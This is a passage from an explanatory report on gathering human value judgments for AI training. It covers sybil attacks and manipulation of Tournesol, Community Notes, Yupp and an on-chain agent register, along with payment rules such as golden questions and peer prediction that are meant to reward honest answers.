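Tournesol also aims for roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median. This favours videos that nearly everyone finds good over videos that half the users love and half hate, but it makes a score easier to lower than to raise. Suppose users with a combined weight of 50 have rated a video honestly, and fake accounts add a weight of 7. Leaving aside the pull towards zero, if the fake accounts all give very low scores, the result drops from the 20th percentile of the honest users' scores to about the 9th. If they all give very high scores, it rises only to about the 23rd.

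### How well Solidago has been tested

Hoang and colleagues tested the software on simulated users. The trustworthy users had broadly similar preferences, while the untrustworthy ones had the opposite preferences and vouched for each other. With a small L, the final scores still correlated positively with the trustworthy users' preferences, apparently even when most users were untrustworthy (the paper says "trustworthy" here, which must be a slip). A larger L gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, so a collector setting L has to choose between accuracy in normal times and protection during an attack.

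The simulation was a fairly easy test of the system, because everyone with a trusted email address was honest. It didn't include trusted accounts that had been hacked or bought.

More than 10,000 people have actively used Tournesol, which shows that the software works at that scale. Several active users thought the new system interpreted their ratings better than the old one, but the team didn't survey users systematically. The paper doesn't report any attacks on the live site, so there is little evidence of how well the system withstands a real attack.

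### Reputation from past ratings

Trust scores on Tournesol don't depend on which videos a user prefers, but Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, judges people by their past ratings. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

In the pilot, the notes with the most "helpful" ratings appeared under posts, regardless of how the raters had behaved before. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) points out that this was vulnerable to polarised rating. X now requires support from people who usually disagree. Its core formula is:

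predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Raters don't tell the program their politics. It estimates all the numbers on the right from the ratings, and raters who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoints.

Suppose the average and the raters' generosity add up to 0.3, and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5. If the first camp rates a note as helpful and the second doesn't, the ratings fit a viewpoint of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.2 for the note. If both camps rate a note as helpful, its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.7. A note needs a helpfulness of about 0.4 to appear, so only the note that both camps rated as helpful would appear. In this example, adding fake accounts to one camp wouldn't change the result, even if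 the camp grew from ten members to ten thousand.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025 had "helpful" status, and 88% still needed more ratings. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* argues that the system often fails to deal with the most consequential falsehoods because they tend to be polarising.

Raters also have reputations. X's documentation page *Contributor Scores* explains that a rater's helpfulness score reflects how well their ratings match the eventual status of the notes. The score counts only ratings that meet certain timing rules, partly to stop people from raising it by rating old notes whose status is already known. The program ignores raters whose ratings match the outcome less than two thirds of the time.

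These human ratings now also determine which AI-written notes X publishes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes how X began letting AI accounts write notes in late 2025, with the same volunteers rating them.

### Manipulation of Community Notes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published only unhelpful ones. Its filter for bad raters worked when there were few of them, but a large enough group changed the outcomes that the filter used to judge them.

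If about 20% of raters targeted only one side's notes, they could suppress all of that side's helpful notes while hardly affecting the other side's. When the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nearly all the notes they targeted.

X had about 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, so 12% would be nearly 140,000 accounts. But someone who wants to remove a few notes only needs to influence the people who rate them, which takes far fewer accounts.

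Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be a real example. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts as unhelpful and wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed. Some of their arguments were correct. Across 84 posts, an unusually high share of notes lost their "helpful" status, but notes about an election are likely to be contentious anyway, so the five accounts may not have caused all the losses. Indicator couldn't establish who was behind the accounts.

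Other campaigns recruit followers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts as unhelpful. The note lost its status after about a day. The reporters found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. The subscribers who responded were presumably real people using their own accounts, so proof of personhood wouldn't have stopped them.

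Coordinated raters could also fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues calculated that, among notes with at least 10 ratings and a helpfulness score below the median, such raters could push up to 10.7% over the publication threshold with fewer than 10 additional ratings. This calculation covers only the core formula. X has other defences, including one that detects groups of people who rate notes together, and the researchers say they have since added protection against this attack. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and another was an intern there, so they know the system well but have an interest in showing that it is safe.

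In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X says that when the program detects "anomalous correlations in ratings", it also stops those ratings from helping a note achieve "helpful" status. This should make it harder to get a bad note published. But the campaigns on Telegram and during the UK election were trying to remove notes, and X doesn't say whether this defence covers that.

### Giving better raters more weight

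Community Notes filters out the worst raters, but its core formula gives the rest equal influence over a note's helpfulness score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked helpfulness well, after allowing for each rater's viewpoint and tendency to rate generously. In effect, the new formula multiplies the note's helpfulness by a number specific to each rater.

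They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The typical rater's weight stayed at about 1, while the bottom 1% of raters had weights below 0.48 and the top 1% had weights above 1.45. With these weights, the system needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. However, the researchers had to measure accuracy against the system's own later estimates, because there is no independent measure of a note's helpfulness.

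The method was good at spotting crude attackers. To simulate them, the researchers replaced some raters' real ratings with random ratings, constant "helpful" ratings, or votes along ideological lines. The method gave the attacker the lower weight in about 96% of pairings with an honest rater.

It was much less effective against coordinated attacks. The researchers simulated 100 groups of 10 to 80 established raters, who all gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The new weights reduced the damage, measured as the square of how far a note's score moved, by 8–39%, depending on group size. This means the scores moved only about 4–22% less.

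### Building a reputation and spending it

The attackers in that last test were hard to stop because they already had good reputations. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could rate honestly for a long time and then use the resulting weight against a few targets. Under X's two-thirds rule, for example, an account with 60 ratings that matched the outcome could add 30 dishonest ones before the filter removed it.

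Goyal and colleagues suggest giving recent ratings more weight, so that a good reputation fades unless the rater maintains it. This would also help people who used to rate carelessly and have improved. But an attacker who needs an account for only one day could still do damage before the account's reputation fell.

A good reputation also makes an account worth buying. A Tournesol account with a trusted address has its own vote and can add as many as 4 more through vouches. A collector could reduce the incentive to buy accounts by limiting how much weight any account can use on one question, whatever its reputation.

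### Newcomers and people without the right address

Reputation systems tend to favour people who are already inside them. Hoang and colleagues admitted in 2021 that Tournesol's email rule excludes most potential contributors, so they planned to add vouching. But to earn a full vote, someone with a Gmail address would need vouches from eight fully trusted users if those users vouched for nobody else, or from 19 if each had vouched for ten people. Someone who knows only a friend of a trusted user might get less than 2% of a vote.

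The minimum weight helps untrusted people on videos that few other untrusted people have rated, but it can leave them with very little weight on popular videos. Suppose a collector used Tournesol's weights for a vote in which 50 people have trusted addresses and 200 don't, and all 250 are real. If 30 of the trusted people and 40 of the others prefer answer A, then 28% of the voters support A. But the 200 untrusted people share a total weight of 7, so A wins with 55% of the weighted vote.

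This would be the right outcome if the 200 accounts were fake, but a collector can't tell from the weights whether they are. People with trusted addresses are also likely to differ from everyone else, since many work or study at universities and international organisations. A collector could accept other evidence instead of a trusted address, such as a biometric check or a personhood credential. This would give full votes to more people, but attackers could try to exploit each new option too.

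Systems based on past behaviour need a starting weight for newcomers. Goyal and colleagues start everyone at 1 and lower the weight of those who rate badly. Making people start at 0 and earn influence would be safer against new fake accounts, but it would slow the system down and silence honest newcomers. It also takes a long record to judge a rater reliably. The researchers split each person's ratings in half and measured the person's quality separately in each half. The correlation between the two measurements was only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings. It was 0.89 for those with at least 500, but few people will contribute that many value judgments to an AI project.

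### When disagreement looks like poor quality

Scoring people by agreement can also penalise minority values. Goyal and colleagues reply that Community Notes is a way of gathering information, not an election, so it is normal to give more weight to people who have been accurate. They also argue that the formula already allows for ideological disagreement, so raters don't lose weight merely for being on one side. In their data, raters with more extreme viewpoints had only slightly lower weights.

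That is reassuring for people whose views fit the main political divide, but the formula represents each person's viewpoint with a single number. Suppose a few contributors to an AI project object on religious grounds to answers that recommend charging interest on loans. If they are spread evenly across the political spectrum, the formula can't attribute their objection to their viewpoint. They would look like poor judges of answers, and their judgments would count for less.

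Goyal and colleagues also point out that an expert who spots a mistake before everyone else will regain influence once others recognise the mistake. This can happen with a factual note, because new evidence may change people's minds. On a question of values, a minority may never persuade the majority, so its members could keep losing influence as long as they answer sincerely.

Requiring agreement between opposing sides works well for finding notes that most people can accept. But if a collector used this requirement to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion, there might be no answer that both sides rated highly, and the collector would still have to choose one.

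People who collect value judgments would do better to base trust on evidence that each account belongs to a different person, as Tournesol does, and to give someone's judgments less weight only for mistakes on questions that have right answers.

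## Do tokens and cash rewards attract people who farm them?

Paying for value judgments gives people a reason to open extra accounts even if they don't care how the model behaves. Cryptocurrency users call this farming, which means doing the required tasks on as many accounts as possible just to collect the rewards. The reward is often a token, a unit of value recorded on a blockchain. A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers store and nobody can easily rewrite.

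A token scheme for value judgments can have up to four parts:

- a digitally signed record of each judgment
- a payout in cryptocurrency, or in credits that people can exchange for it
- a deposit, which contributors lose if the project catches them cheating
- a vote on how the project is run, for example on how much it pays for a judgment

The vote is risky if it depends on how many tokens someone holds. A person who has farmed tokens through 40 accounts has 40 times the votes of an honest contributor with one account, and can use those votes to block stricter checks. If people can trade the tokens, an outsider can buy votes without giving a judgment.

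### What a signed record can prove

To sign a judgment, software turns the record of it into a short fingerprint, using a function that gives a completely different result if even one letter changes. It then combines the fingerprint with a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with a matching public key. If someone later changes "A is better" to "B is better", the signature no longer matches the record. Putting the fingerprint on a blockchain also shows that the record existed by a certain date.

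| Claim | Does a signed record on a blockchain prove it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the judgment since | Yes |
| Someone with a particular key signed it | Yes |
| The collector has published every judgment it received | No, it could have left some out |
| The key's owner has no other keys | No |
| The contributor sincerely thought A was better | No |

a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp* argues that blockchains can assure AI developers of the quality and provenance of feedback, and says of the start-up Yupp that "no one can manipulate the rewards or results". The firm had led the investment in Yupp, so it was not a neutral source. Cryptographic signatures can stop the company or a hacker from secretly altering votes, but they don't stop one person from signing votes with forty different accounts.

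Text on a blockchain is permanent, so a collector that stores full judgments there can't honour a request to withdraw one. It should store only the fingerprint on the blockchain and keep the text somewhere it can be deleted. If a project pays people through a public blockchain, outsiders may also be able to link those people's opinions to their other transactions.

### How Yupp paid for preferences

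Yupp opened to the public on 13 June 2025 with $33 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users typed a prompt, saw answers from at least two of more than 500 AI models, chose the best and gave reasons. Yupp ranked the models by these choices and sold the data to AI developers. Bankless' *train to earn* describes how each choice produced a signed "packet" that the company recorded on a blockchain.

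An ordinary prompt cost 50 credits. After giving feedback, the user scratched a digital card to reveal a reward, usually 0 to 250 credits. The official rate was $1 for 1,000 credits, and Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* reports limits of $10 a day and $50 a month. PaidFromSurveys' *Yupp.ai Review* says users needed at least 6,000 credits to cash out and could do so at most once a day, three times a week and six times a month.

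If the average card was worth 125 credits, a user would have made 75 credits, or 7.5 cents, per comparison after paying for the prompt. The tester for Tom's Guide made $6 in about half an hour but estimated that users would usually make $1–5 an hour. The sign-up bonus may explain the difference, since the reviewer for PaidFromSurveys received 5,000 credits, or $5, for joining.

Users could earn far more by bringing in new accounts than by judging answers. A user who invited someone got 5,000 credits once the newcomer had entered one prompt and given feedback on the answers, and the newcomer got 2,500 on top of any sign-up bonus. Someone who invited themselves under another name could collect 12,500 credits, nominally worth $12.50, for a minute or two of work. Earning the same amount at 7.5 cents per comparison would take about 167 comparisons.

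In practice, a farmer would probably have made less. Yupp didn't offer referrals to everyone, and PaidFromSurveys found one payout method that gave only $0.20 for 1,000 credits, which would reduce the $12.50 to $2.50. The monthly limit also capped each account's withdrawals, but anyone who reached it had a reason to open another account.

It isn't clear how well Yupp could detect repeat accounts. Reviewers describe signing in with a Google account and don't mention an identity check. One person can open several Google accounts, which is why Tournesol doesn't trust Gmail addresses. Yupp may have screened payments instead. The reviewer for PaidFromSurveys earned enough to cash out but was told, without explanation, that the option was temporarily unavailable. This could have been a fraud check, a technical fault or a way to save money, and an honest contributor couldn't have known which.

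### Advice for farmers

The day after the launch, somebody published *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), a "strategic handbook" for "degens", slang for people who gamble on cryptocurrency. It recommends making 10–20 thoughtful comparisons a day and using your main Google account. But it also suggests referring "real friends or well-maintained secondary accounts", and warns against withdrawing so often that it "looks artificial". Although the guide says it isn't about farming, this advice would help a farmer avoid detection.

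The guide shows that people were discussing second accounts almost immediately, but not how many used them. One of its examples of an insightful comment is "Model A demonstrated greater factual accuracy", which someone could paste under almost any pair of answers without reading them. The tester for Tom's Guide noticed that ticking more feedback options earned more credits, so Yupp may have been paying for feedback that looked careful, whether or not it was.

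Yupp's chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, acknowledged in the launch announcement quoted by SiliconANGLE that one user's feedback might be unreliable, but argued that data from millions of users would produce powerful signals. That argument is reasonable if people make unrelated mistakes, but it doesn't hold if thousands of them follow the same guide or ask the same chatbot which answer to choose.

### Why Yupp closed

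Yupp announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing. Nico's *Paid to use AI*, an issue of the start-up newsletter Failory, reports that Yupp had signed up 1.3 million users, offered more than 800 models and collected millions of preferences a month, and that several AI laboratories were paying for the data.

Gupta said Yupp shut down because it hadn't achieved strong product-market fit, meaning that too few customers wanted the product badly enough (TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*). He also wrote that "the future is not just models but agentic systems" (quoted in YesPress' *Pankaj Gupta*). Comparing two answers is less useful when people want an AI to carry out a whole task. The company decided to return its remaining money to investors, according to a statement reposted by Infinity Compliance.

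Another reason Nico gives, citing TechCrunch, is that laboratories were increasingly buying feedback from people with doctorates and other specialists instead of the general public. That makes sense for chemistry or programming, where a specialist can spot mistakes that others miss, but less sense for value judgments, because a doctorate in chemistry doesn't make someone's view of euthanasia more representative.

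None of these explanations involves fraud, and a start-up can easily fail without it. But the closure doesn't show that the data was good either. The 1.3 million figure may overstate the number of people, since Yupp paid a bonus for new accounts.

### Giveaways and matched donations

The guide tells readers to withdraw $1–5 every week and to alternate between two blockchains, which makes little sense for someone who only wants Yupp's ordinary rewards. The writer may have been hoping for an airdrop, in which a cryptocurrency project gives free tokens to its early users. Projects often decide who qualifies after people have used the product, so people try to look active in as many ways as they can, sometimes from many accounts.

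Whether extra accounts pay off depends on how the project divides the tokens. If every active account gets $200 in tokens, someone with 50 accounts gets $10,000. If the project pays in proportion to activity, splitting the same activity among 50 accounts earns nothing extra, but the busiest users get most of the tokens.

People who collect value judgments face the same choice. If they pay a fixed amount per judgment with no limit, nobody needs a second account, but one person can supply thousands of judgments and dominate the data. A limit on each account prevents this only if people can't easily open more accounts.

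Matched donations can make extra accounts even more valuable. Some cryptocurrency communities use quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up donations so that a project receives:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the amounts that the n donors give. If one person donates $100, the project gets $100 and no match. If 100 people donate $1 each, it gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool, or less if the pool is too small to match every project in full. The rule deliberately favours broad support over large donations, so a donor who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts can claim the same match.

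A collector that gives extra weight to principles with broad support also tempts people to fake that support, though for influence instead of money. Someone who only wants money has a reason to fake it only if the collector also pays for broad support.

### Fake feedback in a register of AI agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures on sybil attacks in ERC-8004, a public blockchain register of AI agents that began operating in early 2026. People and programs can use it to look up an agent's reputation before hiring it. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner or operator, but an owner can get around this rule by opening a new account.

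The researchers collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 155,000 in total, and flagged the accounts that appeared to be acting together.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of those accounts flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
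| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of giving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A new account needs a little money to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced where each account's first money came from and flagged accounts whose money led back to the same source. A shared source suggests but doesn't prove that the same person controls the accounts. Strangers could share a source if, for example, they withdrew money from the same exchange or a company paid its customers' first fees. The method would also miss a careful attacker who funded each account from a different source.

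Other evidence suggests that much of the feedback was automated. The largest groups worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, and one account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. On BNB Smart Chain, the 96.3% comes from about 45 flagged accounts, so a few operators could be responsible for nearly all of it.

Few of the raters can be shown to have been customers. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of a payment or a completed task. The researchers also looked for unreported payments by raters on Base, and found that only 6.2% of the accounts had ever sent the kind of payment that agents usually receive.

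Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. This is hard to explain if everyone was only promoting their own agents. Some accounts may have been testing software or trying to make the register look busy.

The register's basic formula makes manipulation easy. It takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a score. To move an average of m from n ratings to a target t, an attacker needs to submit just one rating:

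rating needed = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Limiting scores to a range of 0 to 100 would prevent this. But most agents have so few ratings that the median agent would still need only one extra score of 100 to reach an average of 90.

The ERC-8004 specification warns that the plain average is open to sybil attacks and leaves it to others to build better scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for judging raters don't exist yet.

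The study is weaker evidence about rewards than the percentages suggest, because ERC-8004 doesn't pay people for ratings. Raters pay a small fee, and any benefit is indirect, such as when a good score brings an agent business. The study does show how little genuine feedback may remain when accounts are almost free and nobody checks them. A project collecting value judgments would have the same problem if it let any account vote, though it can limit the scores and choose who sees each question.

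Requiring proof of a real interaction, as Xiong and colleagues recommend, would also help less with value judgments. A collector can easily prove that it showed two answers to an account, but not that anyone read them or formed an opinion.

### When a deposit deters cheating

Xiong and colleagues also suggest making feedback more expensive as its influence grows, for instance by requiring a deposit that a rater loses after a successful dispute. Suppose a cheat can make a gain of g from each extra account, and the collector has a probability p of catching the account before paying. If D is the deposit, the cheat can expect:

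expected profit per account = (1 − p) × g − p × D

Cheating stops being profitable when the deposit, D, is greater than g × (1 − p) / p, where g is the gain from an extra account and p is the chance of catching it. A new account on Yupp has a nominal value of $12.50. With that gain, the deposit must exceed $12.50 if the collector catches half of the extra accounts, $1.39 if it catches 90%, and $112.50 if it catches 10%. The last figure is more than a user can earn in two months under Yupp's limit.

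So deposits work best in a system that already catches most cheats, which is where they are least needed. A large deposit also keeps out honest people who can't spare the money, and those whom the collector wrongly flags lose it. Someone with plenty of money can pay deposits on many accounts and get back the deposit on each one that escapes detection.

People who want influence may also be willing to lose money. If each account requires a $12.50 deposit and has a 50% chance of being detected, an attacker who needs 41 surviving votes to reverse the earlier 520–480 result would have to open about 82 accounts. The attacker would deposit $1,025 and lose about half of it.

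The collector also has to define cheating. It can confiscate a contributor's deposit for opening a duplicate account, or for repeated mistakes on questions with right answers. Confiscating deposits over people's views on assisted dying would be unfair, and doing so when they disagree with the majority would teach them to conform.

### Does higher pay bring more fraud?

Higher pay seems likely to attract more cheats, but how many more is hard to measure. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance in better-paid studies on Prolific, but they also found more in longer studies, and people may turn to a chatbot because a task is long and boring. To separate the effect of pay from that of length, a researcher could randomly assign people different pay for the same task.

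The trade in Outlier accounts is stronger evidence that money matters, because people in Kenya wanted accounts from countries with higher pay. Idena's operators hired people because each account earned far more than local wages. Both groups were attracted by the difference between what an account earned and what it cost to get somebody to use it.

Who can join a survey may matter more than how much it pays. Pew pays people up to $20 for a survey but removed almost nobody from the survey described earlier. Its basic checks may have missed some cheats, but nobody can join its panel repeatedly just by opening accounts. Xu and Malkin gave the same short survey to people on two open platforms and suspected far more people of using a chatbot on MTurk than on Prolific.

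In theory, farming should start fairly suddenly as pay rises. Suppose an extra account costs a farmer $8, including the work needed to collect the reward. Farming loses money if the reward is $7 but makes $1 per account if it is $9, and the farmer can repeat it as long as more accounts are available for $8. Honest people probably respond more gradually, because they value their time differently from one another. A collector can therefore raise pay quite safely if it also makes accounts harder to get, but a sign-up bonus is a bad idea because it goes to farmers before they have done any useful work.

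Not paying contributors removes the reason to farm for money, but some may still cheat to gain influence. Community Notes doesn't pay for the individual ratings discussed earlier, yet the Telegram channels still recruited their followers to vote against notes. Someone who wants a chatbot to promote a political view may also be glad to contribute without pay.

### What it costs not to pay

Unpaid projects tend to attract people who are already interested in AI and have time to spare. *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes a survey of ChatGPT users about the feedback they send through the site. Before they first used ChatGPT, 41% of respondents had used AI, machine-learning or data-science tools for more than basic exploration. The researchers recruited some people with an interest in AI and added others from Prolific to broaden the group, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for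 everyone who sends feedback. Still, it suggests that anyone who relies on a feedback button to collect judgments should check who uses it.

The resulting bias can be as harmful as fraud. If 20% of a population are AI enthusiasts, and 70% of them prefer answer A compared with 40% of everyone else, A has 46% support overall. But if 10% of the enthusiasts volunteer and only 2% of the others do, enthusiasts will make up more than half of the volunteers, and the collector will record 57% support for A.

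Suppose payment raises the response rate to 12% among enthusiasts and 8% among the others, but also attracts farmers, who come to hold 5% of the accounts.

| Who takes part | Measured support for A |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 46% |
| Volunteers only | 57% |
| Paid contributors, with farmers who click at random | 48% |
| Paid contributors, with farmers who all choose A | 51% |

In this invented example, paying participants gives a more accurate result than using volunteers, even if every farmer chooses A. But if farmers made up 20% of the accounts and all chose A, measured support would be 59%, slightly less accurate than the result with volunteers.

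Yupp could have made farming less attractive by letting people spend credits on prompts but not exchange them for cash. People could still have used extra accounts to get more free access to expensive models. Free prompts are also worth most to people who already use AI heavily, so a collector who paid only in prompts would again collect too few judgments from everyone else.

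## Can payments be designed so that honest answers earn the most?

Yupp paid people for comparisons whether or not they had read the answers. A collector could instead pay a bonus that depends on the judgments, so that people who think carefully and report their real views can expect to earn more than people who click at random, copy a chatbot or lie. Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews more than 25 payment rules meant to achieve this when nobody can check whether a judgment is correct. It is easiest to start with questions whose answers a collector can check.

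### Check questions with known answers

Suppose a collector hides 20 check questions among a contributor's comparisons and pays a bonus for at least 18 correct answers. Someone who clicks at random has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting the bonus, while a careful reader who gets each question right 95% of the time has a 92% chance.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good check question has an answer nearly everyone agrees on and looks like all the other questions. They suggest using a reward model to find comparisons with a clear winner. In most of the six public datasets they examined, the reward model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of comparisons where its confidence was highest.

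They then tried such questions with 90 people on Prolific. Those who got every check question right did better on the other comparisons than those who missed at least one. The gap was bigger than with traditional attention checks, which are easy to spot.

However, workers who know that 18 correct answers are enough may reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this, the variance in who gets the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of check questions. Going from 25 to 100 check questions cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4. If workers didn't adapt, it would fall exponentially.

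Check questions don't catch people who lie about their values. Someone who wants a chatbot to discourage assisted dying can answer all 20 correctly, collect the bonus and still misreport their view whenever the topic comes up. The collector can't use comparisons on that topic as checks, because people sincerely disagree about them. A contributor who asks a chatbot for every answer would probably pass too, especially if a reward model picked the check questions.

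### Judging people by whether they prefer the stronger model

Collectors can't easily hide check questions in ordinary chats, since users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user two answers from different models, one of them known to be stronger. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than chance:

chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

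Here μ is how often fully attentive people prefer the stronger model, and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The collector estimates each user's η from their choices and discards the judgments of users with low estimates.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive users' choices, and the careless users picked at random. Training a chatbot on only the choices of the top 80% of users raised its win rate against the original model from 63% to 67% in one test and from 67% to 68% in another.

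No simulated user had unusual preferences, so the experiment didn't test what happens to people who do. Suppose μ is 0.74, as it was for one pair of models in the study. If the stronger model tends to write long answers, someone who likes short ones might choose it 62% of the time, and the formula would give them an attentiveness of 0.5. At 50%, their attentiveness would be 0, the same as for someone who never reads the answers. At 40%, they are clearly not clicking at random, but the scale stops at 0, so they would still look careless.

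Cai and Li acknowledge that μ may differ between users, and suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. That could help a large minority whose members resemble one another, but not someone whose combination of views is rare. A strategic user, however, could keep a high score by choosing the stronger model on most topics and misreporting on one.

### Paying people to agree

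Peer prediction pays contributors by comparing their reports with other people's, so it doesn't require known answers. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored points for typing the same label. The game produced useful labels, but a player who recognised an Iberian lynx would do better to type just "lynx", since the other player probably wouldn't know the species.

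The same problem arises with values. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and people treat their own preference as evidence of what others prefer. Those who prefer A expect 80% of others to choose it, while those who prefer B expect 60% of others to choose A. The table shows what each person can expect to earn if everyone else is honest.

| | $1 for any match: choose A | $1 for any match: choose B | More for rare matches: choose A | More for rare matches: choose B |
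|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | $0.80 | $0.20 | $1.07 | $0.80 |
| Prefers B | $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $1.60 |

If every match pays $1, people who prefer B earn 20 cents more on average by choosing A. The collector would then record nearly unanimous support for A, even though a quarter of the contributors prefer B.

The right-hand columns use a rule called the peer truth serum, which divides the payment by how common the answer is. A match on A pays $1/0.75 = $1.33, and a match on B pays $1/0.25 = $4. Under this rule, both groups earn the most by answering honestly. According to Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, the rule works as long as people who hold an opinion think it is more common than other people do.

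Honesty is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone. But there are other equilibria. If everyone chooses B on every question and the collector keeps the rates fixed, every answer earns $4, compared with an average of $1.20 when everyone is honest. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the answers contain no information about what people think.

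The collector also has to know in advance that about 75% of people prefer A, which is often what the survey is meant to measure.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum gets this information from the contributors. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking everyone for their own answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

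score = ln(x / y) + α × Σ xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ)

Here x is the share of people who gave the same answer as the contributor, and y is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for that answer. The second part scores the contributor's own prediction by adding up xₖ log(pₖ/xₖ) over every possible answer k, where xₖ is the actual share of people who gave that answer and pₖ is the share the contributor predicted. This sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. α sets how much predictions count.

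Suppose the people in the earlier example predict honestly. Those who prefer A predict that 20% will choose B, and those who prefer B predict 40%. The actual share is 30%. With α set to 1, the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 70% | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| B | 25% | 30% | +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.18 |

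Geometric averages of the predictions don't have to add up to 100%. B is the minority answer, but it scores better because more people chose it than the group expected. The collector converts the scores to money and adds a flat amount so that nobody has to pay.

People don't know the result when they answer, so the rule has to give honest answers the highest expected score. Someone who prefers B expects 40% of people to choose it. They also expect the other 60% to predict only 20%, which makes the average prediction about 26%, so they expect B to be surprisingly common. Someone who prefers A expects 20% to choose B and an average prediction of about 23%, so they expect B to be surprisingly rare and A surprisingly common. Each group expects its own answer to score better, which is why Prelec could prove that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who think they are in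 a minority.

The proof requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and differ only because each treats their own opinion as evidence. Lehmann points out that people often start with very different beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to test and train AI models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using the method in practice.

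This is a serious problem for value judgments. On an often-polled subject such as abortion, most people may already know roughly how opinion divides. Predictions will then match the results, every answer will score about zero, and honesty will earn nothing extra. People may also overestimate a minority's size. If 3% of contributors hold a religious view and everyone else predicts 10%, their answer is rarer than predicted and scores about −1.2. A believer who knows about this overestimate can earn more by hiding their view.

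### A payment rule for pairwise comparisons

Many peer prediction rules assume that all the questions are alike and that the answer to one tells you nothing about the answer to another. Comparisons don't fit this assumption, since someone who prefers A to C and C to B will probably prefer A to B. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this connection to set payments.

Suppose Ann compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cara compares C with A. Ben's and Cara's answers together may imply which of A and B is better. If they do, Ann gains 2 points for agreeing with the implied answer and loses 2 for disagreeing.

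| Ben chooses | Cara chooses | Ann's pay if she chooses A | Ann's pay if she chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | +2 | −2 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | +2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |

In symbols, Ann's payment is:

payment = sᵢsⱼ − sᵢsₖ

Each s is 1 if the person chose the first item in their pair and −1 if they chose the second. Ann is i, Ben is j and Cara is k. The collector can add a constant so that nobody loses money.

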